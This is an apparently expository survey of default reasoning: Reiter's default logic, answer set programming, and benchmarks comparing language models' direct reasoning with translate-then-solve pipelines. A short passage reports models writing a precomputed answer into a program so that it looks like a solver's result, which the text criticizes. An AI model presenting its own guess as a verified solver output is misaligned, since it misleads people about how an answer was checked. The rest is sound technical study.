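# Default reasoning in language models, with and without a non-monotonic solver

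## Defaults, exceptions and the two ways to compute what follows

Default reasoning uses rules that hold in the normal case but allow exceptions. For example, a hospital may let doctors read a patient's record unless the patient has blocked access. A doctor who sees no sign of a block can open the record without first proving that none exists. If a block turns up later, she loses that permission. Law, medicine and everyday planning depend heavily on these default rules, and researchers in artificial intelligence have studied their logic since the 1970s.

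Large language models process such rules in contracts, policies and instructions. A model can read the rules and state the answer itself. It can also rewrite the rules as a formal program and pass it to a solver, software that computes exactly what follows from the program. Comparing the two methods requires a fixed definition of the right answer, which takes care to choose because the same rules and facts can support more than one acceptable set of conclusions.

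### Monotonic and non-monotonic reasoning

Classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, is monotonic, meaning that new premises can add conclusions but never remove one. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, contrast this with an everyday example. Professor Jones likes an espresso in the café after lunch, so at one o'clock a colleague who needs to see her concludes that she is there and sets off. Near the café, the colleague finds people streaming out of the building because of a fire alarm and drops the conclusion. The original inference was sensible, but it assumed that the day was normal.

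Reasoning is non-monotonic when new information can force us to withdraw an earlier conclusion. Philosophers often speak of defeasible reasoning, which reaches provisional conclusions that exceptions or stronger rules can defeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* gives the field's standard example. We infer that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, and we withdraw the inference when we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

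Classical logic can handle exceptions if they are written into the rule, for example by saying that every professor who is not abnormal teaches and then defining "abnormal". Brewka and colleagues see two obstacles to this. The list of possible exceptions is hard or impossible to complete. Even with a complete list, nobody could apply the rule to Professor Jones without first proving that she is not on it, and often we know only that she is a professor. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, make a related complaint about systems that have language models translate text into first-order logic or into the input of SMT solvers (satisfiability modulo theories, a widely used family of monotonic tools). They object that once such a system derives a conclusion, no added fact can retract it. The complaint is fair, though it concerns the logic more than what a careful programmer can do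 with it. For a closed set of facts, a programmer can write out by hand exactly when a professor teaches, and a monotonic solver will then give the right answer, but each new exception means rewriting the formula.

### Reiter's default rule and its extensions

The formal account behind most of the work on language models comes from the logician Raymond Reiter. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treats default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn. His default rule has three parts:

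```
A : B1, ..., Bn / C
```

A is the prerequisite, B1 to Bn are the justifications, and C is the conclusion. The rule licenses C if A is derivable and each justification is consistent with what one accepts. "Professors normally teach" becomes:

```
prof(x) : teaches(x) / teaches(x)
```

Under this rule, if x is a professor and it is consistent to suppose that x teaches, we conclude that x teaches. A default theory is a set of such rules together with a set of facts.

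The hard part of the definition is the word "consistent". Consistency with the facts alone is too weak a test, since other defaults may have added conclusions that conflict with this one. The justification has to be consistent with everything one ends up accepting, and what one ends up accepting depends on which defaults one has applied. Reiter dealt with the circle by turning it into a check on guesses:

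1. Guess a set S of sentences.
2. Strike out every default that has a justification S contradicts.
3. Drop the justifications from the remaining defaults, which leaves ordinary inference rules of the form "from A, infer C".
4. Starting from the facts, derive everything that these rules and classical logic yield.

If the result is exactly S, then S is an extension, which is one acceptable set of conclusions from the theory. Otherwise, the guess fails. The last step also excludes sentences that contradict nothing but are unsupported, because every member of an extension needs a derivation from the facts.

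### The professor who is also the chair

Xiu and Liu (2025), in *MultiLogicNMR(er)*, a benchmark of default reasoning with several extensions, use an example that Brewka and colleagues had worked through earlier. J is a professor and J is the chair of a department. Professors normally teach, and chairs normally do not:

```
prof(x)  : teaches(x)  / teaches(x)
chair(x) : ¬teaches(x) / ¬teaches(x)
```

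Each default either contributes its conclusion or does not, so there are four guesses to check.

- **The two facts alone.** The guess contradicts neither justification, so both defaults survive and yield both teaches(J) and ¬teaches(J). That is more than the guess contained, and it fails.
- **The facts with teaches(J).** The guess contradicts the justification of the chair default, which drops out. The professor default survives and yields teaches(J). The result matches the guess, so this is an extension.
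- **The facts with ¬teaches(J).** Now the professor default drops out, the chair default yields ¬teaches(J), and the result is again an extension.
- **The facts with both.** An inconsistent set contradicts every justification. Both defaults drop out, only the facts remain, and the guess fails.

The theory therefore has two extensions and does not rank one above the other. In one, J is a typical professor and teaches, and in the other, J is a typical chair and does not teach.

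Small changes in wording alter the number of extensions, as the variants in Brewka and colleagues show. Without the fact that J is chair, the theory has one extension, in which J teaches. With that fact and a strict rule that no chair ever teaches, it again has one extension, in which J does not teach. A person or machine that reads "chairs normally do not teach" as "chairs do not teach" has therefore replaced a theory with two extensions with a theory that has one. A theory can also have no extension, as with the single default "if it is consistent to suppose that a is false, conclude a". If a guessed extension leaves out a, the default applies and produces a, but if it includes a, the default is blocked and nothing supports a.

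### Skeptical and credulous answers

With two extensions, whether we conclude that J teaches depends on which policy we choose. Skeptical reasoning accepts only what holds in every extension, while credulous reasoning accepts what holds in at least one.

Xiu and Liu turn the two policies into labels for test questions. In the skeptical mode, a statement is True if it holds in every extension, False if its negation holds in every extension, and Unknown otherwise. "J teaches" holds in one extension and its negation in the other, so its skeptical label is Unknown.

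In the credulous mode, a statement is True if it holds in some extension, False if its negation holds in some extension, and Unknown if no extension contains either. One extension contains teaches(J) and the other contains ¬teaches(J), so the credulous answer is yes to both "does J teach?" and "does J not teach?" Credulous reasoning allows this because it accepts each statement separately, and no single extension contains both. However, True and False now both fit the same question. Xiu and Liu avoid this clash by discarding from their credulous data every theory in which a question and its negation each hold in some extension, which would exclude their own illustration.

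A variant in the instructions to human annotators adds the rule that someone who teaches usually has a teaching assistant. The professor, now named John, has an assistant only in the extension where he teaches, and neither extension contains the claim that he lacks one. "John has a teaching assistant" is therefore Unknown in the skeptical mode and True in the credulous mode.

The right mode depends on the task. Xiu and Liu recommend skeptical reasoning for legal work, which demands a high degree of certainty, and credulous reasoning for creative problem-solving, where the aim is to explore possibilities. Brewka and colleagues point out that in diagnosis and planning the extensions are often of interest in themselves, because each one is a different solution to the problem. When a language model is tested on a question with several extensions, the question needs to state which mode to use.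 Otherwise two different answers can both be correct, and the score will mix up faulty reasoning with a misunderstood instruction.

### From default rules to answer set programs

Checking guesses by hand works for two defaults, but twenty defaults have about a million combinations. Brewka and colleagues report that default reasoning, even in its propositional form (without variables), is harder than classical propositional reasoning under the standard assumptions of complexity theory. Even if a classical theorem prover could answer every query in a single step, finding the right combination of defaults would still be as hard as the classic intractable search problems. The field therefore relies on specialised solvers.

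Most published comparisons with language models use answer set programming (ASP), a logic programming language for defaults and exceptions. An ASP program is a list of rules of the form `head :- body.`, where `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters stand for variables. A solver such as clingo, the most widely used, can return all of a program's stable sets of conclusions, which are called answer sets or stable models.

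Xiu and Liu credit the translation from default rules into ASP to Baral and Gelfond, in *Logic Programming and Knowledge Representation* (1994). It turns the default `A : B1, ..., Bn / C` into the rule

```
C :- A, not ¬B1, ..., not ¬Bn.
```

The requirement that B1 be consistent has become the requirement that the negation of B1 be underivable. The translation applies when the facts, justifications and conclusions are all literals (an atomic statement or the negation of one) and each prerequisite is a literal or several literals joined by "and". For such theories the answer sets of the program are exactly the extensions of the theory. The professor example becomes:

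```
prof(j).
chair(j).
teaches(X)  :- prof(X),  not -teaches(X).
-teaches(X) :- chair(X), not teaches(X).
```

In the last rule the justification was ¬teaches(X). Its negation is teaches(X), and so the condition reads `not teaches(X)`.

The definition of an answer set follows the same pattern of guess and check. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which one guesses a set S, deletes every rule with a condition `not p` where p is in S, and then deletes the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules. S is an answer set if it is a minimal set that satisfies the resulting program, which contains no `not`. For the guess {prof(j), chair(j), teaches(j)}, one deletes the last rule because teaches(j) is in the guess. The third rule becomes `teaches(j) :- prof(j).`, and together with the facts it produces exactly the guessed set. The guess with -teaches(j)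 in place of teaches(j) succeeds in the same way, and clingo returns only these two answer sets.

The translation does not cover the strict rule that no chair ever teaches, because that rule is a general sentence and not a literal. A programmer can write `-teaches(X) :- chair(X).`, which gives the expected result for J. But an ASP rule runs in only one direction, so it does not support the inference that anyone who teaches is not a chair, which follows from the strict rule in classical logic.

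### Two kinds of "not"

The professor program contains two kinds of negation. Default negation, written `not p`, is true when the program cannot derive p. Strong negation, written `-p`, is true only when the program derives that p is false. Older logic programming had only default negation. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991) added strong negation in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* because the older languages could not deal directly with incomplete information. They also identified the enlarged programs with a special case of Reiter's default theories.

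The difference appears when the program has no information about whether p is true or false. Lifschitz's *Two-Valued Logic Programs* describes an answer set as consistent but possibly incomplete, meaning that it never contains both p and -p and may contain neither.

| The answer set contains | `not p` | `-p` |
|---|---|---|
| p | false | false |
| -p | true | true |
| neither | true | false |

"Give penicillin if the patient is not allergic" can reasonably be translated into a rule with either of two conditions. With `not allergic(P)`, a patient whose chart has no allergy entry receives the drug, whereas with `-allergic(P)`, a patient receives it only if something in the program establishes that there is no allergy. The two rules give different results for exactly those patients whose charts have no entry.

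English often marks the distinction with words other than "not". One of the template sentences in Xiu and Liu is "If someoneA is not gorgeous, then he is grieving, unless he is huge." The corresponding rule is `grieving(X) :- -gorgeous(X), not huge(X).` The English "not" becomes strong negation (`-`), and "unless" becomes default negation (`not`).

A programmer can also connect the two negation signs with the rule `-p :- not p.`, which makes p false whenever nothing supports it. Under this closed-world assumption, an airline database that lists no five o'clock flight from Chicago to Dallas returns the answer that there is none. The assumption is itself a default, so adding the flight to the database withdraws the conclusion.

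### The running example

The hospital policy, with one further clause, reads: doctors may read a patient's record unless the patient has blocked access, and a block does not count in an emergency. In ASP this takes two rules:

```
may_read(D,P) :- doctor(D), patient(P), not ab(D,P).
ab(D,P)       :- doctor(D), blocked(P), not emergency(P).
```

The predicate `ab` is short for "abnormal" and marks the cases in which the permission lapses. The first rule lets doctor D read the record of patient P as long as the case is not known to be abnormal. The second makes a case abnormal if P has blocked access and there is no known emergency, so the exception is itself a default with an exception. Both rules are translated from defaults as described above. The first default has "doctor and patient" as its prerequisite, ¬ab as its justification and may_read as its conclusion. The second has ¬emergency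 as its justification and ab as its conclusion.

Let Ana be a doctor and Tom a patient, so that every version of the program contains `doctor(ana).` and `patient(tom).`

**When nothing is known about a block,** the second rule lacks the `blocked(tom)` it needs, so `ab(ana,tom)` cannot be derived. The condition `not ab(ana,tom)` therefore holds, and the first rule gives `may_read(ana,tom)`.

If Tom has blocked access, the program gains the fact `blocked(tom)`. No emergency is derivable, so the second rule derives `ab(ana,tom)`, which stops the first rule from applying and removes the permission. The guess-and-check test confirms this. For the guess `{doctor(ana), patient(tom), blocked(tom), ab(ana,tom)}`, the first rule is deleted because `ab(ana,tom)` is in the guess, the second loses its `not` condition, and the remaining program derives exactly the guess.

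**Tom has blocked access and there is an emergency.** When `emergency(tom).` is also added, the second rule fails on `not emergency(tom)`. `ab(ana,tom)` can then no longer be derived, so `may_read(ana,tom)` can be derived again.

| Facts added | ab(ana,tom) | may_read(ana,tom) |
|---|---|---|
| none | absent | present |
| blocked(tom) | present | absent |
| blocked(tom), emergency(tom) | absent | present |

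Adding one fact removed a conclusion, which no monotonic logic allows, and adding a second restored it. Each version of the program has exactly one answer set, so the skeptical and credulous answers are the same. There is only one answer set because the rules do not form a loop. The permission depends on the absence of ab, which depends on the absence of an emergency, and the chain stops there. Ren and colleagues call a program stratified when no chain of dependencies leads through a `not` back to its starting point. The professor program is unstratified because teaching depends on the absence of not-teaching, which depends on the absence of teaching.

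The middle case needs one convention. The answer set lacks may_read(ana,tom), but it does not contain -may_read(ana,tom) either. Under the labels that Ren and colleagues use, a statement is false only if its strong negation is in the answer set, and so "Ana may read Tom's record" would count as unknown. Access rules usually work the other way, and a missing permission is a refusal. One can apply that reading when looking at the output, or build it into the program with a closed-world rule:

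```
-may_read(D,P) :- doctor(D), patient(P), not may_read(D,P).
```

The emergency condition involves the same kind of choice. With `not emergency(P)`, a block takes effect if no emergency is on record, without anyone having to certify that there is none.

### Other families of solvers

ASP is one of several formalisms for such rules. Defeasible logic attaches priorities to rules, so that the stronger of two conflicting rules prevails, and if neither is stronger the logic draws neither conclusion. If the chair rule outranks the professor rule, defeasible logic concludes that J does not teach, whereas plain ASP returns two answer sets. Other formalisms also use priorities. Brewka and colleagues mention several versions of default logic with preferences among defaults, one of which can also reason about the priorities themselves, with applications in law, and *Preferred Answer Sets for Ordered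 Logic Programs* uses an order among rules to select preferred answer sets. Prolog-style systems instead start from a question and work backwards through the rules, treating `not p` as true when the attempt to prove p fails, which is called negation as failure. *Soundness and Completeness of a Logic Programming Approach to Default Logic* (Antoniou and Langetepe, 1994) showed that for some classes of default theories this procedure computes answers that correspond exactly to the extensions. The procedure works well for the hospital program but not for the professor program, where proving that J teaches requires failing to prove that J does not teach, which in turn requires failing to prove that J teaches, so a standard Prolog system loops forever.

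### Two routes to the same answer

In direct reasoning, the language model answers from the text without a solver, and it may or may not write out its steps. The simplest prompt in Xiu and Liu contains the facts and rules in English, instructions on when to answer True, False or Unknown, and a request for the label alone. Other prompts add solved examples or describe a procedure for finding the extensions. In every version, the model has to interpret the sentences and work out which defaults still apply. For Tom's emergency, it has to infer that the emergency cancels the block and the permission therefore stands.

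In translate-then-solve, the model translates the text into a formal program and a solver computes the answer. Xiu and Liu test a basic form, in which the model writes ASP code and clingo runs it. Ishay and Lee also return clingo's output to the model, which then revises the program or accepts the result. For Tom's emergency, the model only has to write the two rules and the four facts, and clingo works out the cancellations. Clingo's result is correct for the program it receives, but whether that program matches the hospital's policy depends on the model.

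Both routes have the same correct answer because the rules and facts determine it before any model sees the question. To build their benchmark, Xiu and Liu generated default theories, computed the labels with clingo, and then put the rules into English with templates. If a model recovers the original program from the English and reads the solver's answer sets in the right mode, it will get the correct label. A model that answers directly has to find that label without the solver's complete list of extensions.

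## Three answers to the question and the argument for each

Researchers disagree about whether the language model should do this inference itself. Ishay and Lee would leave it to a solver, which can check every extension exactly. The argument for direct reasoning is that a model can use information about a situation that a program omits. Xiu and Liu worry that a model makes mistakes when it writes the program, and that the solver doesn't correct them.

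### The solver should draw the conclusions

A skeptical answer is a claim about all extensions. Ishay and Lee argue that it requires enumerating possible worlds, which they call "challenging for autoregressive token prediction", in which a language model writes one word fragment after another. An ASP solver does this routinely because it is designed to compute answer sets.

Direct reasoning can go wrong when J is both a professor and a chair. A model asked whether J teaches may apply the professor rule, find that nothing contradicts the conclusion, and answer True. Every step is sound, and the resulting set is an extension. But the skeptical answer is Unknown, and to find it the model has to go back and apply the chair rule first. Each such person doubles the number of extensions, so ten of them give 1,024.

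A solver can check whether J teaches in every answer set without listing them all. In ASP, a rule without a head forbids whatever its body describes, so adding `:- teaches(j).` to the program removes every answer set in which J teaches. If clingo still finds an answer set, that set is a counterexample, and the skeptical answer cannot be True. If it finds none, and the original program had at least one, then J teaches in all of them. Clingo reports that there are none only after an exhaustive search, whereas a model may write "J teaches in every case" without having checked every case.

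Ishay and Lee also care about where the model's effort goes. A model that answers directly uses its intermediate text to walk through the possibilities. In their pipeline it uses that text to write and revise a program, and the solver does the walking. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, explain why many people expect this to scale better. Ten variables with five possible values each have almost ten million assignments, but a program only has to declare the ten variables, the five values and the constraints. (Their own tests disappointed the expectation, since translation also deteriorated sharply on the larger problems.)

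Defaults in particular translate closely into ASP. In the hospital policy, for example, each clause became one rule. On this view, writing down what a sentence means is easier for a language model than working out what twenty such sentences jointly imply.

### How hard the inference is

Complexity theory makes part of this argument precise. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. It is in co-NP if every "no" answer has such a proof. The classes Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ, one level higher, are defined like NP and co-NP, except that the checker can also use an oracle that answers any NP question in one step. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

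*The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics* (Stillman, 1992) placed default reasoning on the higher level. For theories without variables, the credulous question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete and the skeptical question is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Both results hold even if every default has the form of "professors normally teach", where the justification and the conclusion are the same. The survey *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) also credits Gottlob, who independently established the complexity of both questions in the same year. The difficulty has two layers because one has to find the right combination of defaults and, for each combination, determine what follows from it in classical logic.

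ASP without disjunction removes the second layer. Marek and Truszczyński (1991), in *Autoepistemic Logic*, proved that deciding whether a program has a stable model (an answer set) is NP-complete. In the proof in *Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming* (Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues, 2001), membership in NP is the easy half. Guessing a set and making the deletions that the definition of an answer set requires leaves only plain if-then rules, and a computer can derive all their consequences in polynomial time.

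For the other half, they use rules to imitate a machine that may choose among several moves at each step. With three moves, the pattern is:

```
move1 :- not move2, not move3.
move2 :- not move1, not move3.
move3 :- not move1, not move2.
accept :- not accept.
```

The first three rules force each answer set to contain exactly one move, much as the professor program forces a choice between teaching and not teaching. The last rule eliminates every candidate in which the rest of the program does not derive `accept`. The full program therefore has an answer set exactly when some sequence of choices leads the machine to accept, and finding an answer set is as hard as any problem in NP.

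The skeptical question for such programs is co-NP-complete, and Dantsin and colleagues report that strong negation leaves both results unchanged. Allowing a rule to conclude "p or q" raises the complexity of the skeptical question back to Π₂ᵖ. The default theories in Xiu and Liu translate into programs without disjunction, so questions about them are at the lower complexity level.

These worst-case results also apply to the solver. Clingo may run for a very long time on some programs, and Ishay and Lee stop it after 80 seconds. But a solver either returns the right answer for its program or does not finish, whereas a language model that stops reasoning too early still produces an answer, which may be wrong.

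Many policies also fall outside the hard cases. A stratified program without variables has a single answer set, which a computer can find in polynomial time. With variables, Dantsin and colleagues show that the time stays polynomial if the rules are fixed and only the list of facts grows, as it does when a hospital admits more patients. The hospital policy is stratified, and Tom's case requires following a short chain of cancellations, with no search, so complexity gives little reason to send it to a solver. The complexity argument is strong when defaults conflict and nothing ranks them.

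### The model should reason directly

Brewka and colleagues criticized classical logic because nobody can list every exception to a rule. The same criticism applies to an ASP program, where an exception blocks a rule only if someone has written it down.

Suppose the case notes mention that the hospital suspended Ana yesterday. The policy doesn't mention suspended doctors, because whoever wrote it took for granted that they lose access. A faithful translation contains `doctor(ana)` and no rule about suspension, so clingo derives `may_read(ana,tom)`. A language model given the same notes may well refuse access, because its training data includes a great deal of text about suspensions.

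A defender of the solver can reply that the model should put this knowledge into the program:

```
ab(D,P) :- suspended(D), patient(P).
```

That works, but the model must first identify that suspension matters, which is the difficult part. It must also identify every such point before the solver runs, because clingo cannot re-examine the notes.

Translation also discards what words mean, because clingo treats predicate names as arbitrary labels. If the notes describe Tom as unconscious and bleeding, and the translator writes `unconscious(tom)` and `bleeding(tom)`, the rule about `emergency(P)` will not treat his case as an emergency. A person would see the connection at once, and so would most language models, but the program contains it only if the translator adds another rule or chooses the right predicate from the start.

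Xiu and Liu recognise that such knowledge matters, although they do not argue for direct reasoning. They criticise an earlier dataset, δ-NLI, for mixing non-monotonic reasoning with common sense. Their own benchmark states all its facts and rules explicitly, which isolates the logic but removes the common sense that should give direct reasoning its advantage. Their method has a language model carry out a solver's algorithm step by step. In one comparison on another dataset, it did worse than plain prompting only on questions with a single reasoning step, which they suggest may need more common sense.

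The remaining argument is that models keep improving. Amonkar and colleagues write that "the reported triumphant performance of formalization predates the advance of large reasoning models", meaning models that write long intermediate reasoning before they answer. With such models, direct solving did better in most of their comparisons. They compared direct answers with programs in Python or for an SMT solver, on scheduling, trip planning and logic puzzles, which contain no defaults. They still want better translation into programs, because a person can inspect a program. Their findings support the claim that earlier results favoring solvers may no longer hold, but don't show whether this is true for default rules.

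Letting a model supply unwritten exceptions is also risky. A model that is allowed to refuse Ana because she is suspended might also refuse her because she works in another department, even though the policy permits access from other departments. An auditor checking what the written policy allows would count that refusal as an error, however sensible it sounds.

### The solver moves the error into the translation

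Xiu and Liu accept that solvers reason rigorously, but they object that automatic formalization, the step before the solver, is "prone to grammatical and semantic errors and information loss".

A grammatical error, such as a missing full stop, prevents the program from running. Clingo reports the problem, and the model can try again.

With a semantic error, the program runs but has the wrong meaning. A translator might render "unless the patient has blocked access" with strong negation:

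```
may_read(D,P) :- doctor(D), patient(P), -blocked(P).
```

As with the penicillin rule, the difference affects patients with no entry on the subject. Ana can no longer read their records, and clingo reports no error.

Information loss can be just as quiet. Suppose the translator drops the clause about emergencies and writes:

```
ab(D,P) :- doctor(D), blocked(P).
```

The program still grants permission when Tom has not blocked access and withholds it when he has. It fails only when a block and an emergency coincide, so someone who tested only the first two cases would approve the program.

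Amonkar and colleagues found mistakes of this type in programs written by current reasoning models. In one program, a meeting window that should have run from 9 to 18 ran from 9 to 16. The solver's messages cannot reveal this mistake, because a schedule for the shorter window is consistent. They call this a great safety concern for real applications.

They also describe programs that defeat the purpose of translating. The model works out a solution in its intermediate text and then writes that solution into the program, with no constraints and no search. In the hospital example, the program would contain only the fact `may_read(ana,tom).`, which clingo would return. The answer would look like a solver's result even though it came from direct reasoning.

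All of this is compatible with the complexity argument, because someone can believe both that solvers should do the search and that language models write poor programs. Xiu and Liu roughly hold both views, and their remedy keeps the solver's search procedure but drops the formal program. Ishay and Lee instead keep the program and have the model repair it.

### When the pairing wins

A short formula brings the positions together. Let *d* be the accuracy of direct reasoning on some set of questions, and let *t* be the share of those questions for which the model writes a program that preserves the meaning of the text. Some of the other programs will give the right answer anyway, as the one without the emergency clause does in two cases out of three. Call the chance of that *g*. With an exact solver, every faithful program gives the right answer, so

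```
accuracy of translate-then-solve = t + (1 - t)g
```

This exceeds *d* when

```
t > (d - g) / (1 - g)
```

If the three labels (True, False and Unknown) are equally common, a natural starting value for *g* is 1/3. A broken program would score 1/3 if it always returned Unknown or if its answers had no relation to the truth. Useful values for *d* are 0.59 and 0.85, roughly what Ishay and Lee measured for unaided models on skeptical questions and on questions with stated priorities between rules, respectively.

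| Chance *g* that a wrong program is right | *t* needed if *d* = 0.59 | *t* needed if *d* = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| 1/3 | 0.385 | 0.775 |
| 2/3 | any value | 0.55 |

When *g* is 1/3 and direct accuracy *d* is 0.59, the pairing is more accurate than direct reasoning even if the model mistranslates six questions in ten. When *d* is 0.85, the model must mistranslate fewer than one in four. Each additional point of *d* raises the required translation accuracy *t* by one and a half points. Better models do not automatically favour direct reasoning, however, since Amonkar and colleagues observed that a model that solves problems well often formalizes them well too. The pairing stays ahead if *t* rises enough to meet the higher requirement.

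The formula assumes that the solver finishes, that someone reads its output in the right mode, and that the text alone determines the correct answer. Programs that do not run must count as wrong, which lowers *g* unless the system falls back on a guess. The value of *g* also depends on the set of questions. If most patients have never blocked access, a program without the emergency clause will look nearly perfect, but it will look far worse in an emergency department. The comparison also treats all errors as equally serious and ignores the cost of running each method.

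### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how large *d* is. Someone who expects models to stop at the first extension will estimate a low *d* for conflicting defaults, and the solver then does better even with mediocre translations. There is reason to estimate a much higher *d* if one has in mind policies like the hospital's, with one answer set and a short chain of exceptions.

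Researchers dispute the value of *t* for a similar reason. Ishay and Lee think recent models have probably seen enough ASP code in training to write it with little guidance. Xiu and Liu think translation errors are common enough to justify a method that avoids translation. Both could be right about different texts, since a sentence built from a template is easier to translate than a paragraph of hospital regulations.

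Detecting wrong programs also helps the pairing. Suppose the system detects half of its wrong programs, never rejects a good one, and answers the affected questions directly with its usual accuracy. With *d* at 0.85 and *g* at 1/3, the required *t* falls from 0.775 to about 0.63. If the system detected all of its wrong programs, the pairing could never do worse than direct reasoning. Ishay and Lee see some hope for detection, because a wrong program that runs produces concrete answer sets, which the model can compare with the original problem. But the same model misread the text when it wrote the program, and it may misread it again and accept the wrong program.

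Better translation and checking cannot ensure that the text contains the knowledge needed for the answer. In the case of Ana's suspension, a program can reproduce every sentence of the policy and still give her access. That result is correct if the hospital wants to know what its written rules permit, but it does not establish whether Ana should open the record.

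## How well models reason about stated defaults without a solver

The case for a solver depends on *d*, a language model's accuracy without one. Several groups have measured *d* on problems that state every rule and fact. The model needs no outside knowledge and writes no program, so any error is a mistake in reading the text or drawing the inference.

Xiu, Xiao and Liu (2022) built an early benchmark of this kind, *LogicNMR*. Each problem is about one person and has up to twelve default rules in template English, such as "If someone is dynamic then he is cute, unless he is petite." Five new facts arrive one at a time, each with a question, and an ASP solver computes the correct answers. They fine-tuned three older language models (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) on examples of the task. On new problems with the same number of updates, the models scored between 94.4% and 99.7%.

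A RoBERTa model trained to handle exceptions in problems with one update did much worse when there were more updates. It got 99.6% of problems right with one update, but only 60.1% with two and 50.0% with three, where guessing gives 33%.

Xiu and colleagues also kept the logic simple by allowing no rule to derive an exception to another rule, which guarantees a single extension. The hospital policy, as written in ASP above, breaks this restriction because its second rule derives the `ab` that blocks the first.

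LogicBench, which Parmar and colleagues published in 2024, covers several kinds of logic and includes patterns of default reasoning. According to a summary by Ren and colleagues, language models performed poorly on it even when a problem needed only one inference rule. Models scored much higher on later tests of single inferences, though part of the improvement may come from how the questions were balanced.

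### Single inferences

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tests 28 models on 20 patterns of inference. It expresses defaults as generics, sentences like "Birds fly" that allow exceptions even though they contain no word such as "normally". A typical question gives the model "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog", and asks whether we can defeasibly infer that David has a tail. In the basic condition, the model must answer with only yes or no.

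| Premises | Proposed conclusion | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. | Tweety flies. | yes |
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. Tweety does not fly. | Tweety flies. | no |
| Birds fly. Penguins do not fly. All penguins are birds. Tweety is a penguin. | Tweety does not fly. | yes |
| Heavy blocks are on the table. A and B are heavy blocks. A is not on the table. | B is on the table. | yes |
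| Quakers are pacifists. Republicans are not pacifists. Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican. | Nixon is a pacifist. | no |

The last pattern, the Nixon diamond, has the same structure as the example of the professor who is also the chair. The expected answer "no" means that the conclusion does not follow from the premises, which corresponds to the skeptical label Unknown.

The answer key comes from expert judgments in the literature on non-monotonic logic, not from a solver. Ordinary people do not always share these judgments. In earlier experiments, subjects often resisted applying a default to someone they knew violated a different one.

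The main score covers 15 patterns on which the experts agree. Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0%. Eleven other models scored between 78% and 89%, seven scored close to 50%, and three versions of Code Llama scored far below that. Replacing ordinary words with nonsense ones, such as "dogs" with "zarpies", made little difference. The models' rates of answering yes stayed close to those for the ordinary version, with an average correlation of 0.95.

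Kirkpatrick and Sterken put the guessing level at 50%, which is right for random guessing, but a model that always answered yes would score about 80%, because by their definitions the correct answer is yes for twelve of the fifteen patterns. Phi-2 and two of the Llama 2 models scored between 78% and 80%, which is weak evidence that they can reason with defaults. The 96% scores are much better evidence. Even if all of Claude 3 Opus's mistakes were on questions whose answer is no, it would still have got about four in five of those right.

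Another of their tests gives more reason to suspect that models tend to say yes. They replaced "can we defeasibly infer" with "does it deductively follow", which changes the correct answer to no, because a rule with exceptions doesn't guarantee that a particular bird follows it. On the simplest pattern, the first in the table, the 28 models averaged 80.5% correct on the defeasible question and 25.1% on the deductive one. Models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. Either the models did not distinguish the two questions or they read "Birds fly" as "All birds fly", though Kirkpatrick and Sterken also consider that some models may default to yes.

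Models did much better when the premises contradicted the default. If the text said that Tweety does not fly, they averaged 87% accuracy in not inferring that he does. Some models had more trouble when two defaults conflicted, as in the Nixon diamond, where the Claude models generally scored above 80% but one version of GPT-4 Turbo scored below 50%.

The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. On the pattern with the blocks, "defeasibly conclude" and "defeasibly infer" produced almost the same ranking of models. With "is it reasonable to conclude", the correlation with the original scores dropped to 0.54, and the correlation disappeared when the premises were also put into one long if-clause. A hospital administrator would be more likely to ask what is reasonable than what is defeasible, so a high score on the technical wording may not carry over to the administrator's questions.

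### Whole programs

Policies usually contain several rules whose consequences depend on each other. Ren and colleagues tested this with ASPBench, which gives 14 models finished ASP programs, so the models have nothing to translate. The programs average between 11 and 16 rules, with 10 to 14 facts. Models see them either as code or in stiff template English that preserves both kinds of negation. In the English version, `not p` becomes "there is no evidence that p is true", and `-p` becomes "p is explicitly false". The solver DLV2 supplies the correct answers.

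There are three tasks, each with 1,000 problems:

- **Entailment.** The program has exactly one answer set, and the model decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown.
- **Verification.** The model sees a program and a proposed answer set, and decides whether the proposal is correct. About half of the proposals are correct, and each of the others contains one alteration.
- **Computation.** The model writes out one complete answer set.

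The first two tasks use the macro-F1 score, which resembles accuracy but gives every label equal weight. Computation requires an exact match with one of the program's answer sets. These are the results when the models saw code:

| Model | Entailment | Verification | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.563 | 0.519 | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.674 | 0.547 | 0.256 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.976 | 0.873 | 0.817 |
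| o3-mini | 0.982 | 0.859 | 0.600 |
| o4-mini | 0.972 | 0.800 | 0.645 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.672 | 0.645 | 0.240 |

The bottom three named models are reasoning models, and they make few mistakes on entailment. If we treat their scores as accuracies, *d* is about 0.97. If *g* is 1/3, a solver would improve on direct reasoning only if the model translated more than 95% of the problems faithfully. For GPT-4o, which scores 0.563, a translation rate of about 35% would be enough.

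The mistakes on entailment were also mostly of one kind, wrongly answering "unknown". The 14 models gave that answer 47.2% of the time, although it was correct in only 26.6% of cases, and they rarely confused true with false. In a hospital that treats a missing permission as a refusal, this mistake does no harm when the correct answer is "false", but it locks out a doctor whom the policy would admit when the correct answer is "true".

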